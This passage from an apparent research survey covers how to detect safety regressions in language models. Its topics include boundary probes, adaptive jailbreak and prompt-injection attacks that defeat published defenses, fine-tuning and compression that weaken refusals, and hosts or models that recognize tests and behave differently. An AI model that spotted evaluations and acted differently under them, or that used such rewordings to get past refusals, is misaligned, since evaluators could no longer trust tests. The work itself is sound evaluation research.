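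A host that recognizes a probe can answer it with the original model and use the modified one for all other queries. Without such filtering, a customer using SDBF would need about 30 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels; with it, they would need at least 708,000. Even the best method under filtering needed 2,589 queries, whereas ordinary images needed 221. Probes kept their advantage in a few cases where the host had trained its detector on the wrong method.

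Hoque and colleagues disguised the probes with a method that kept its images close to ordinary ones. These images were harder for the host's detectors to catch, but those the method successfully modified changed label only 7.2% of the time, hardly more often than ordinary images.

A developer who tests its own model has much less to fear from this. It controls which model answers, so nobody can swap in the old version when a probe arrives. The probes remain as sensitive as before, and it doesn't matter that a host could have recognized them. The theorem does have one consequence for such a developer: sensitive probes are not typical inputs, so their results don't estimate how much ordinary behavior has changed. The same modifications that changed half of the SDBF labels changed only 7% of the labels on ordinary images. (A different risk, that the model itself recognizes a test and behaves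 differently, does apply to a developer's own tests.)

Having tests recognized is a bigger concern for outside testers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied relays, which resell access to other companies' models and can save money by substituting a cheaper one. They warn that a relay could inspect prompts and send suspected probes to the genuine model. Their own test uses 250 requests and five questions, each answered by picking from a short list of options. A relay that looked for this pattern could probably find it. Outside safety tests have a related problem even without deliberate cheating, because unannounced changes weaken the connection between published evaluations and the system people use (*Silent Updates*, 2026). An auditor who suspects that a provider is filtering tests may do better with prompts that resemble ordinary traffic,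 although more of them will be needed if the provider is honest.

### From changed tokens to weaker refusals

None of these experiments measured refusals. Chauvin and colleagues' border inputs are short fragments of text for which the model rates two next tokens as almost equally likely. When the tie breaks, the model has changed, but it may have become safer, less safe or neither. Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm when one provider replaced failed hardware, and Miao and colleagues found that a change of settings could trigger an alarm even when the model itself had not changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that compressed models can change many answers, from right to wrong and from wrong to right, while their overall accuracy stays about the same.

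A safety probe therefore has to be on the boundary between refusing and complying, and the tester has to record whether the model's response changes to compliance or to refusal. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured the share of previously refused prompts that models answered after their working memory of the conversation was compressed. Near the boundary, this measure can mislead if the model's output is random. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and happened to refuse it in the first test, it has a 50% chance of complying in the second, even if the model hasn't changed. To correct for this, the tester must also count the prompts that moved from compliance to refusal, as McNemar's test does.

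Determining the direction of a change takes more prompts than detecting the change. Suppose an update breaks the tie on every border prompt, three quarters of them toward compliance. Five border prompts could be enough to show that the model had changed, but showing that it had moved toward compliance would take about 23, for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

Each safety probe also usually needs a longer reply and a judge, because the first token often doesn't settle whether a reply is a refusal. Two tokens may tie because they begin two different refusals. The judge adds noise too. Larsen found that for one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, at least 9 of the 81 prompts that seemed unstable at temperature zero had five identical replies, and only the judge's labels differed. Many other unstable prompts varied between refusal and partial help. Across the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed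 category at least once, but only 11.4% did when partial help counted as refusal.

Judge errors are a particular problem when border prompts are rare. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 1,000 harmful requests half the time and always refuses the rest, and the judge mislabels 1% of the refusals in that second group. Trying each request three times and selecting those with mixed results would find 7 or 8 of the 10 real border prompts, along with about 29 false ones. About four fifths of the selected prompts would be false, so a tester would have to confirm each one with new samples.

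Prompts near the refusal boundary seem to be rare among plain requests, at least for some larger models. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), which tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 405B, found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Mild rewording may bring more requests into range. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of reworded prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that got past the refusal. Small changes in wording can therefore turn a refusal into compliance, which is what a tester needs to find prompts near the boundary. The result doesn't show that those prompts were unusually fragile, since seven rewordings per prompt, each with a 6% chance of success, would produce the same result.

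Raising the temperature also makes more outcomes uncertain. In Larsen's tests, 13% to 24% of harmful prompts changed category between random seeds at temperature 1, on average about two and a half times the share at temperature zero. The drawback, as the signal-to-noise formula shows, is that a higher temperature flattens the response curve, so the outcome of an already balanced prompt shifts less for the same change in the model. Rewording can move a prompt toward the boundary without flattening the curve, so it is the better choice when a suitable rewording exists.

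## Why robustness research insists on the strongest attack

Deliberately testing with weak attacks goes against a firm rule in the neighboring field of adversarial robustness, the study of how well models withstand inputs designed to make them fail. Researchers in that field judge a defense by the strongest attack anyone can mount against it. They adopted this rule because many defenses that had resisted weak attacks failed against stronger ones.

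### Image defenses that fell to better attacks

Most of the early work concerned image classifiers. An attacker changes an image so slightly that a person would still see the same thing, but the classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers commonly limit how far the attacker may move any color value of any pixel. This limit is written ε, and a typical setting is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step scale usually used for color. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

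The usual attack follows the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error responds to a small change in each pixel. If the gradient is useless, the attack fails even when some small change would fool the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this problem obfuscated gradients. A defense can cause it by including a step that has no usable gradient, by adding randomness, or by chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

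Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference whose developers had argued that they withstood attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The earlier attacks had missed vulnerabilities that were already there. One of the other two defenses, adversarial training, trains a classifier on attacked images. It kept 47% accuracy under attack, and a stronger test two years later lowered that only to 44%.

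Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned such lessons into advice. They call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works. They therefore ask testers to design adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the defense. Running an existing attack with default settings isn't enough, since its designers tuned it against older defenses. They also recommend basic checks on the attack itself. An attack that takes many steps should do better than one that takes a single step, and success should reach 100% when the attacker may change the image without limit. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) followed the main recommendation by developing adaptive attacks for thirteen defenses.

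Designing a good attack for every new defense takes skill, and even researchers who tried to follow the advice sometimes failed. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced an automatic minimum test called AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models, and all but one were less robust than reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One classifier appeared 89.5% robust against one of the four attacks and 0% against another.

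Researchers continued to overestimate robustness after AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reported that a newly proposed image defense was only very slightly robust.

### The same pattern in language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models. Some targeted jailbreaks and others prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. The defenses included special instructions to the model, extra training and separate filters. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

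Nasr and colleagues blame the original tests, which used either fixed sets of old attack prompts or generic automated attacks with small budgets. A competition with more than 500 entrants produced stronger attacks than the researchers' own automated search. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the entrants collectively succeeded every time.

They assumed an attacker with large computing resources and asked only whether each defense would hold, without trying to measure how hard it was to break. They also warned that their figures are not necessarily comparable between defenses. Two defenses that both failed more than 90% of the time may therefore have taken very different amounts of effort to break.

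Two papers from 2026 found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, a guard that kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defenses that had done best on fixed tests. Nasr and colleagues found higher rates, but their attackers and tasks were different, so the lower rates don't show that defenses have improved.

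Some defenses have withstood strong attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. But a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attacker was trying to extract secrets, which code can probably recognize more easily than harmful advice. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) leaves open whether related defenses, which restrict the actions an AI agent may take, would survive a strong attacker who knows the rules.

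### Why a failed attack proves so little

A security claim covers every attack that the threat model allows, so a single successful attack refutes it. The threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A failed attack shows only that the system resisted that attack, and real attackers have no reason to choose the method that the developer tested.

Random testing has the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attacker who searches for it, however, may find it quickly.

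The same point can be written as an inequality. Let R be the true robust accuracy, the share of images on which no permitted attack succeeds. A tester who tries a limited set of attacks A on N images learns only that

R ≤ (1/N) · Σₓ minₐ c(x, a)

where c(x, a) is 1 if the classifier still labels image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Adding an attack to the set can lower the right-hand side but never raise it. The minimum is taken separately for each image because attacks may succeed on different ones. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, robust accuracy looks like 60% under either alone, but it could be as low as 20% under both.

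High measured accuracy can therefore mean that the defense is strong or that the attack is poor. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack also gives users no way to tell which.

### Two meanings of "weak"

An attack can be weak because the attacker is allowed only a small change to the input, or because the attacker searches carelessly and misses changes that would have worked. The history above is mostly about careless searches, so it gives little reason to object to a thorough search within a small limit.

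A tight limit on changes and a poor search are easy to confuse, because both produce low success rates. In principle, tightening the limit can never make an attack more successful, since the looser limit already allowed every change that the tighter one allows. In practice, a search can succeed more often under a tighter limit. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked one image classifier with a limit on the total change and succeeded on 63.5% of images. When they also tightly capped the change to each individual value, success rose to 67.25%. They attribute such increases to the search. The search under the looser limit must have missed at least some successful changes.

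Simple mistakes can also weaken the search for adversarial examples. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that in the original evaluation of a defense called Sabre, a 100-step attack did worse than a one-step attack, a warning sign on Carlini and colleagues' checklist. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results.

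An experiment by Croce and Hein shows how a poor search can measure something other than the margin. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number changes none of its decisions, so the margin, which is the smallest change to an image that alters the decision, stays the same. Yet this rescaling greatly changed the robust accuracy measured with a standard gradient attack, because almost all of the gradient had vanished with the original scores.

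### Measuring the margin with the smallest successful change

A minimum-perturbation attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier fail:

m(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here x is the image, y its correct label, δ the change and f the classifier. The distance m(x) is the image counterpart of a safety margin. An attack with a fixed limit only shows whether m(x) is above or below that limit, but a tester can narrow down the distance by repeating the attack with different limits, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does.

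Once the tester has a distance m(x) for each image, the robust accuracy at any limit ε is the share of images with m(x) greater than ε. Plotting this share against ε gives a curve that starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and falls to zero. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed using such curves in place of a score at a single limit. The median distance is the limit at which half of the attacks succeed, so it corresponds to the midpoint of the response curve for jailbreaks.

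*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) shows why the limit matters. The table lists the error rates under attack for three classifiers trained on the same small images. Standard training does not aim for robustness, and robust-loss training is an alternative to adversarial training.

| Largest permitted change | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robust-loss training |
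|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% |

The standard classifier's error is already at its maximum at 8/255, but it can still rise substantially at 1/255. Testing at only one small limit can mislead, however, because adversarial training gives the lowest error in the table at 1/255 but not at 4/255 or 8/255. Scionis and colleagues found that such changes in ranking are common. Under one measure of distance, 17 of the 20 defenses they tested on the same kind of images moved at least five places in the ranking as the limit changed.

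Small changes to inputs can also distinguish models that look alike on ordinary tests. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, compared neural networks that predict how regions of the human visual system respond to images. The networks were almost equally accurate, but they differed much more in how far their predictions moved when a search altered the images too slightly for people to notice.

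Even a thorough search gives only an upper bound on m(x), because a smaller successful change may exist. Testers can narrow the gap by combining attacks and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds for each image. Scionis and colleagues built combinations that used up to 12,000 passes through the model per image. On classifiers they hadn't used in the design, the combinations scored at least 98%, where 100% means matching the best result from their whole pool of attacks. An attack outside the pool could still find smaller changes.

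### Two classifiers that both score zero

Suppose an update turns classifier A into classifier B and reduces the margin of every image by 1/255. Both versions label all 100 test images correctly when nobody attacks them. For A, the smallest successful change is 1.5/255 for 20 images, 2.5/255 for 30, 3.5/255 for 30 and 4.5/255 for 20. A perfect search would give these robust accuracies:

| Largest permitted change | A | B | Difference in points |
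|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1/255 | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| 2/255 | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| 3/255 | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| 4/255 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At 8/255, the test correctly shows that neither version is secure, but not that B is worse. At 2/255 or 3/255, the loss is obvious. The area under each curve equals the average margin, which is 3/255 for A and 2/255 for B, so the full curves give the exact size of the loss.

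A search that misses some successful changes may still detect the loss if it misses the same share on both versions. If it finds only half of them, A scores 90% and B scores 75% at 2/255. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 15, but B still scores lower.

The comparison fails when the update also affects the search. Suppose B's gradients are less useful, so the search finds 90% of the successful changes on A but only 30% on B. At 2/255, measured robust accuracy is then 82% for A and 85% for B, so the weaker version looks slightly stronger. Allowing a larger change makes the error worse. At 8/255, the figures are 10% for A and 70% for B.

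Such reversals happen with real classifiers. In Croce and Hein's results, one model scored lower than another against a single gradient attack (61.7% to 71.4%) but higher against all four attacks together (59.5% to 36.5%), so a tester who used only the single attack would have chosen the less robust model.

### Security claims and version comparisons

The strongest-attack rule is right for absolute claims, such as the claim that a model withstands attackers with certain knowledge and resources. Results from a weak attack cannot establish such a claim.

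An attack limited to small input changes is better for comparing two versions of a model than one that already succeeds almost everywhere, provided that the search for a successful change works equally well on both versions. Testers can check this by giving the search more steps, or by adding a different kind of attack, and seeing whether either version's result changes.

Reusing attacks can also bias a comparison between two versions of a model. If a search finds inputs that succeed against the old version, the new version may resist some of them only because the search wasn't aimed at it, so replaying them makes the new version look safer than it is. A fair comparison either repeats the same search from scratch on each version or uses inputs that the tester chose without looking at either version's responses.

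Language models make both measurements harder because there is no agreed distance between two wordings of a request. Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can cause large and unpredictable shifts in behavior. Testers therefore can't raise a limit in even steps, as they can with pixels. They can count how many attempts a search needs to succeed, but this count depends on the quality of the search as well as on the margin.

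A fixed mild rewording avoids this problem because it involves no search, but it tests only one wording of each request. Nasr and colleagues warn that a defense built using known attacks may work only against those attacks. A model trained on the test's rewordings could likewise pass without gaining any margin against others.

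## What fine-tuning and compression do to the refusal margin

The example of versions A and B assumed that an update can reduce a model's safety margin while the model still refuses every plain request. Experiments with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, suggest that real updates can do this. Some of the studies below count refusals of plain requests, some look inside the model and some attack it, but none does all three on one series of updates.

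### Losses that plain requests already reveal

Some updates weaken refusals so much that no subtle test is needed to detect it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models extra refusal training until neither complied with any harmful request in the test set. They then fine-tuned both models on everyday instructions with harmless, helpful answers, adjusting all the parameters in some runs and using LoRA (low-rank adaptation) in others. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The table gives attack success rates on plain requests.

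| Model | Extra refusal examples | Before | 100 harmless examples, all parameters | 100 harmless examples, LoRA | 5,000 harmless examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

A jump from 0% to 60% is easy to detect, because five plain requests would then have a 99% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. A developer might also notice other damage, such as the first Llama model's drop from 66% to 52% on a broad knowledge test after all its parameters were adjusted. The first Qwen model lost only 3 points on that test, so its safety loss would have been easier to overlook without a safety test.

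When the same Qwen model was trained with LoRA, plain requests succeeded 0.1% of the time after 100 examples and 21.2% of the time after 5,000. The first 100 examples may have removed almost no margin, or they may have removed a good deal of it and the plain requests were too weak to reveal the loss. We can't tell which from success rates on plain requests.

The size of the loss varies greatly between updates. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning on everyday instructions usually caused such a rise. Training on math problems or medical exam questions mostly left compliance within a few points of the original, although the math problems raised it by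 23 to 35 points in one model.

In fine-tuning, new content seems to damage safety more than the training process itself does. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model twice on the same questions, once with human-written answers and once with the model's own. The human-written answers made it much more harmful than its own did. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively little damage in their tests. The damage was far greater when the data paired helpful answers with harmless requests that the model had initially tended to refuse. The model seems to have become less inclined to refuse requests in general, including harmful ones.

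Removing suspicious examples from the training data only partly helps. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety, and the success rate still exceeded 52% in every case. A developer therefore can't conclude that an update has left the refusal margin intact just because the training data is harmless.

### The gap between refusing and complying

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for a smaller margin directly. They can read its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, define a gap at the first token of the answer:

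gap = (highest logit of any refusal token) − (highest logit of any affirmative token)

A positive gap between refusal tokens, such as "Sorry", and affirmative tokens, such as "Certainly", favors refusal. Li and Liu measured this gap on 520 harmful requests in three small models. The median gaps were −3.8, 0.8 and 2.4 before the models' instruction and safety training, and 1.5, 12.7 and 14.8 afterwards.

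A model could lose much of this refusal margin without any visible effect. If it sampled only from its two leading tokens at a temperature of 1, a gap of 12.7 logits would make it begin to comply about once in 330,000 attempts. An update that removed 5 logits, more than a third of the gap, would raise this to about once in 2,200. A tester who sent 100 plain requests would still have a 96% chance of seeing only refusals.

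The first token doesn't always decide the answer, so a second measure compares whole responses. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define the refusal preference margin as

m = log p(refusal | request) − log p(helpful answer | request)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the complete response. They use it for harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, but the same formula works for harmful ones. Every additional token lowers the probability of a response, so m depends on the length and wording of the two responses. A tester therefore has to use the same pair on both versions of a model.

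Both quantities measure the strength of a model's tendency to refuse when it isn't under attack. The safety margin is how much pressure it takes to overcome that tendency. The tendency and the margin should usually rise and fall together, but an update could also leave the tendency unchanged and make it easier for an attack to overcome.

### A lower refusal rate can have two causes

A model may refuse fewer harmful requests because it has become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or because it has become more willing to answer everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments, separates these causes. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

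d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The separation d′ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The criterion c is the threshold for refusing, and a higher c means that the model refuses less overall.

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied these formulas to 17 open models that accept images as well as text. Five could run with or without step-by-step reasoning, which made 22 settings. Each received 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky, first as text alone and then with a blank white image attached. The image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. The d′ and c values below follow from the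 published refusal rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, without → with image | Harmless requests refused, without → with image | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | 1.11 → 1.12 | 0.26 → 1.10 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | 1.75 → 1.02 | 0.92 → 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | 1.54 → 1.21 | −0.52 → −1.25 |

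The first two models both refused about half as many harmful requests once an image was present, but for different reasons. LLaVA distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as before but refused fewer of both. Pixtral refused about the same share of harmless requests as before, so it had become worse at telling them apart from harmful ones. A tester who sent only harmful requests couldn't have detected this difference between the models.

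This experiment shows how a shift in refusals looks at different starting points, though it isn't an example of degradation because the models themselves didn't change. With the image, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.5% to 93.4% (4 points), and its refusals of risky-sounding harmless requests fell from 50.8% to 27.8% (23 points). Both shifts are about 1.0 in log-odds. The harmless requests started in the steep middle of the response curve and the harmful ones near its end, so a tester would need about six times as many harmful requests as harmless ones to detect the change.

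Borderline harmless requests can therefore serve as sensitive probes that involve no attack. In all 14 settings where refusals of both harmful and harmless requests changed clearly, they changed in the same direction. But testers need both kinds of request to interpret a change. The Pixtral result shows that a model can lose protection against harmful requests while its refusals of harmless ones stay the same. A developer may also reduce unnecessary refusals on purpose, which would look like a loss of margin to anyone who tested only harmless requests.

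### Internal changes behind steady refusals

Cao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can change a model internally while it still refuses harmful requests. They trained linear classifiers on each original model's internal state to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied those classifiers, without retraining, to every fine-tuned version. They read the state at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer begins.

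The classifiers at the end of the request worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer, harmful requests had drifted toward the harmless side. Cao and colleagues measured the remaining distance with d′, here calculated from the classifier's scores instead of refusals, and divided it by the original model's d′. The table lists the four models whose compliance stayed closest to the original in the versions that kept their refusals.

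| Model | Original compliance with harmful requests | Compliance where refusals held | Separation left where refusals held | Separation left where refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% | 89–102% | 27–34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 1.4–3.8% | 62–89% | 44–53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.3–1.0% | 88–99% | 57–76% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 0.3–2.8% | 78–91% | 41–50% |

Six fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B refused about as often as the original but had lost 11% to 38% of the separation, which is the pattern latent degradation would produce. In Llama, the separation hardly changed unless refusals also weakened.

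Some or all of the narrowing in Qwen3-8B may be general drift, because fine-tuning changes the state just before the answer in many ways that have nothing to do with safety. Cao and colleagues checked this with a second set of classifiers, which judged only whether a request was long or short. Where refusals held, these classifiers kept a median of 72% of their separation, compared with 87% for the harmfulness classifiers. Attacking those six versions with a mild rewording would have helped to distinguish drift from a real loss of margin, since only the latter should make the attack succeed more often.

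The timing is also suggestive, because the internal change was nearly complete before most of the behavioral change occurred. In one set of training runs that ended with weaker refusals, the separation had fallen to 50% of its original value after 25 of the 200 training steps, and it ended at 45%. By step 25, compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found a similar delay when they tracked the parameters of Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 everyday instructions. They first trained a copy on harmful data and recorded the direction in which its parameters moved. The harmless fine-tuning moved the model's parameters in the same direction. Early on, the parameters moved 6 units, while a safety score from a separate rating model fell only from about 5 to 4. The parameters then moved more slowly,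 but the score dropped below 1. A model that starts on a flat part of the response curve would behave this way, because early losses of margin would barely affect its answers and later ones would affect them a great deal.

Fine-tuning seems to leave the model's ability to recognize harm intact but weaken the link from recognition to refusal. Guo and colleagues found that the refusal logits still rose through the layers of a fine-tuned model, but the compliance logits rose earlier and went higher. Replacing its final-layer state with the one from before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the gap. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final-layer state almost completely determines the next token. Ten safety examples also brought attack success back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, which is better evidence that the knowledge survived.

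### Compression

There is much less evidence on compression than on fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggesting that storing a model's parameters with 2 bits makes it more vulnerable than storing them with 4 or 8. The studies discussed earlier found that quantization mostly changes answers the model was already unsure about, but those studies tested exam-style questions, not refusals.

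If refusals follow the same pattern, compression could increase harmful answers even without pushing the model toward compliance on average. Suppose a model at temperature zero refuses 90 harmful requests with a gap of 1 logit and answers another 10 with a gap of −1. Compression adds a random error to each gap, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About 14 refusals then become answers, while only one or two answers become refusals, so harmful answers rise from 10 to about 23 even though the average gap hasn't changed. This happens because far more requests started on the refusing side. If all 90 refusals had a gap of 12 instead, the same errors would almost never change one, and only a mild attack that brought the gaps close to zero would reveal them.

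### Several attack strengths on the same models

A direct test of the case for weak attacks would apply attacks of several strengths to models with different safety margins. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) came close to this test, using very small models trained on an artificial language. Some combinations of task and content in that language counted as unsafe, and the correct response to them was a fixed refusal token. The paper tested three kinds of safety training, each at a larger and a smaller learning rate (the size of each training step). The first column of scores shows how accurately each model produced refusals for plain unsafe inputs. The other columns show how accurately it carried out unsafe tasks under three jailbreaks.

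| Safety training | Learning rate | Refusal on plain unsafe inputs | Weakest jailbreak | Mixed-content jailbreak | Unfamiliar-format jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Larger | 99.9% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Unlearning | Smaller | 99.9% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Preference training | Larger | 99.6% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Preference training | Smaller | 100.0% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
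| Imitating refusals | Larger | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitating refusals | Smaller | 100.0% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |

On plain inputs, the six models' refusal scores lie within 0.4 points of each other. The scores span 6.5 and 7.7 points under the two strong jailbreaks and 65 points under the weakest. The response curve predicts this pattern.

Some models also rank differently under the strong jailbreaks than under the weakest one. Unlearning at the larger learning rate looks much safer than at the smaller rate under the weakest jailbreak (27.1% against 51.2%), but slightly less safe under the mixed-content jailbreak (98.3% against 95.2%). Preference training shows the same reversal. A single margin with the same steepness for every model can't produce this, so either the models differ in steepness or the jailbreaks test different margins. In both cases, a good result under the weak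 attack didn't guarantee a good result under the strong ones.

The scores count correct output tokens, not whole responses. Jain and colleagues also scored how accurately the models carried out the plain unsafe tasks, which ranged from 5% to 73%. For some models, the task and refusal scores add up to well over 100%, so they can't be shares of the same set of answers. The task scores spread the models over 68 points, slightly more than the weakest jailbreak did. Measuring responses to plain requests more finely may therefore sometimes show differences between models that a count of refusals misses.

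Jain and colleagues varied how the models became safe but not how much safety a later update removed, though their methods could do both. One of their attacks adds inputs to the prompt that are learned in ten steps of gradient descent, and it becomes stronger as more inputs are added. They could also apply any fraction of the parameter change that safety training had caused. Applying more than the full change made the models that had learned by imitating refusals more resistant to jailbreaks.

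*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes a similar control for full-size models. Moving the parameters step by step toward those of the copy trained on harmful data made the models steadily less safe. None of the experiments described here combines this control with a range of attacks on a full-size model. To do so, a tester would run plain requests, a fixed rewording and a strong search at each step, and record which success rate changed first. Until then, the claim that weak attacks are the first to reveal a small loss still rests mainly on the statistics and on indirect evidence.

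Guo and colleagues varied the pressure on degraded models in one way, by making their answers begin with an apology. This pushes the model toward refusal, so it acts like an attack of negative strength. For the Llama model with 256 extra refusal examples, the apology cut attack success after fine-tuning from 85.7% to 34.8%. For the Llama model with about 10,000, it cut success from 59.6% to 2.1%. The log-odds of attack success differed between the two models by 1.4 without the apology and by 3.2 with it, so the apology revealed a larger difference in their remaining tendency to refuse. When a degraded model already complies with most plain requests, a push toward refusal may be a better probe than any attack.

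### Why internal readings don't replace attacks

Even if researchers can read a gap or a d′ inside the model without attacking it, it is difficult to know whether that reading measures what an attacker would exploit. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a score that judges whether a request is harmful using the model's attention, the record of which parts of the prompt it draws on. The score worked well on plain requests, rating the harmful request higher in 94% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless request.

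Luo and colleagues then put 100 harmful requests into ready-made jailbreak templates and recorded which attacks worked on Llama 3.1 8B. The templates raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 27%. When a successful attack was paired with a failed one, the successful one scored as more harmful only 22% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter based on the score, set to block about 5% of harmless requests, stopped 42.5% of failed attacks but only 14.8% of successful ones.

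This reversal makes sense if the model refuses more often when it represents a request as more harmful, because the attacks that succeed are then the ones it represents as least harmful. The score contains information about refusals, but a filter that flags high scores will tend to miss the attacks that succeed. A score that separates harmful from harmless requests may therefore still fail to predict which attacks succeed.

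The results of Cao and colleagues illustrate the same problem for regression tests. A developer who applied their classifier at the end of the request would have found no degradation in any of the 138 versions, even though 84 of them had clearly weaker refusals. Applied just before the answer, the classifier did track the loss. Researchers could tell which reading to trust only by checking the models' answers.

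Readings of refusal itself do better but are still imperfect. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tracked the difference between compliance and refusal logits at each token of the answer, across four models and three kinds of attack. Averaged over the first five tokens, this difference ranked successful attacks above failed ones 77% of the time. A first-token reading can also miss a late refusal. In 40% of failed attacks and 8% of successful ones, the model leaned toward compliance before its answer began but toward refusal on average during the answer.

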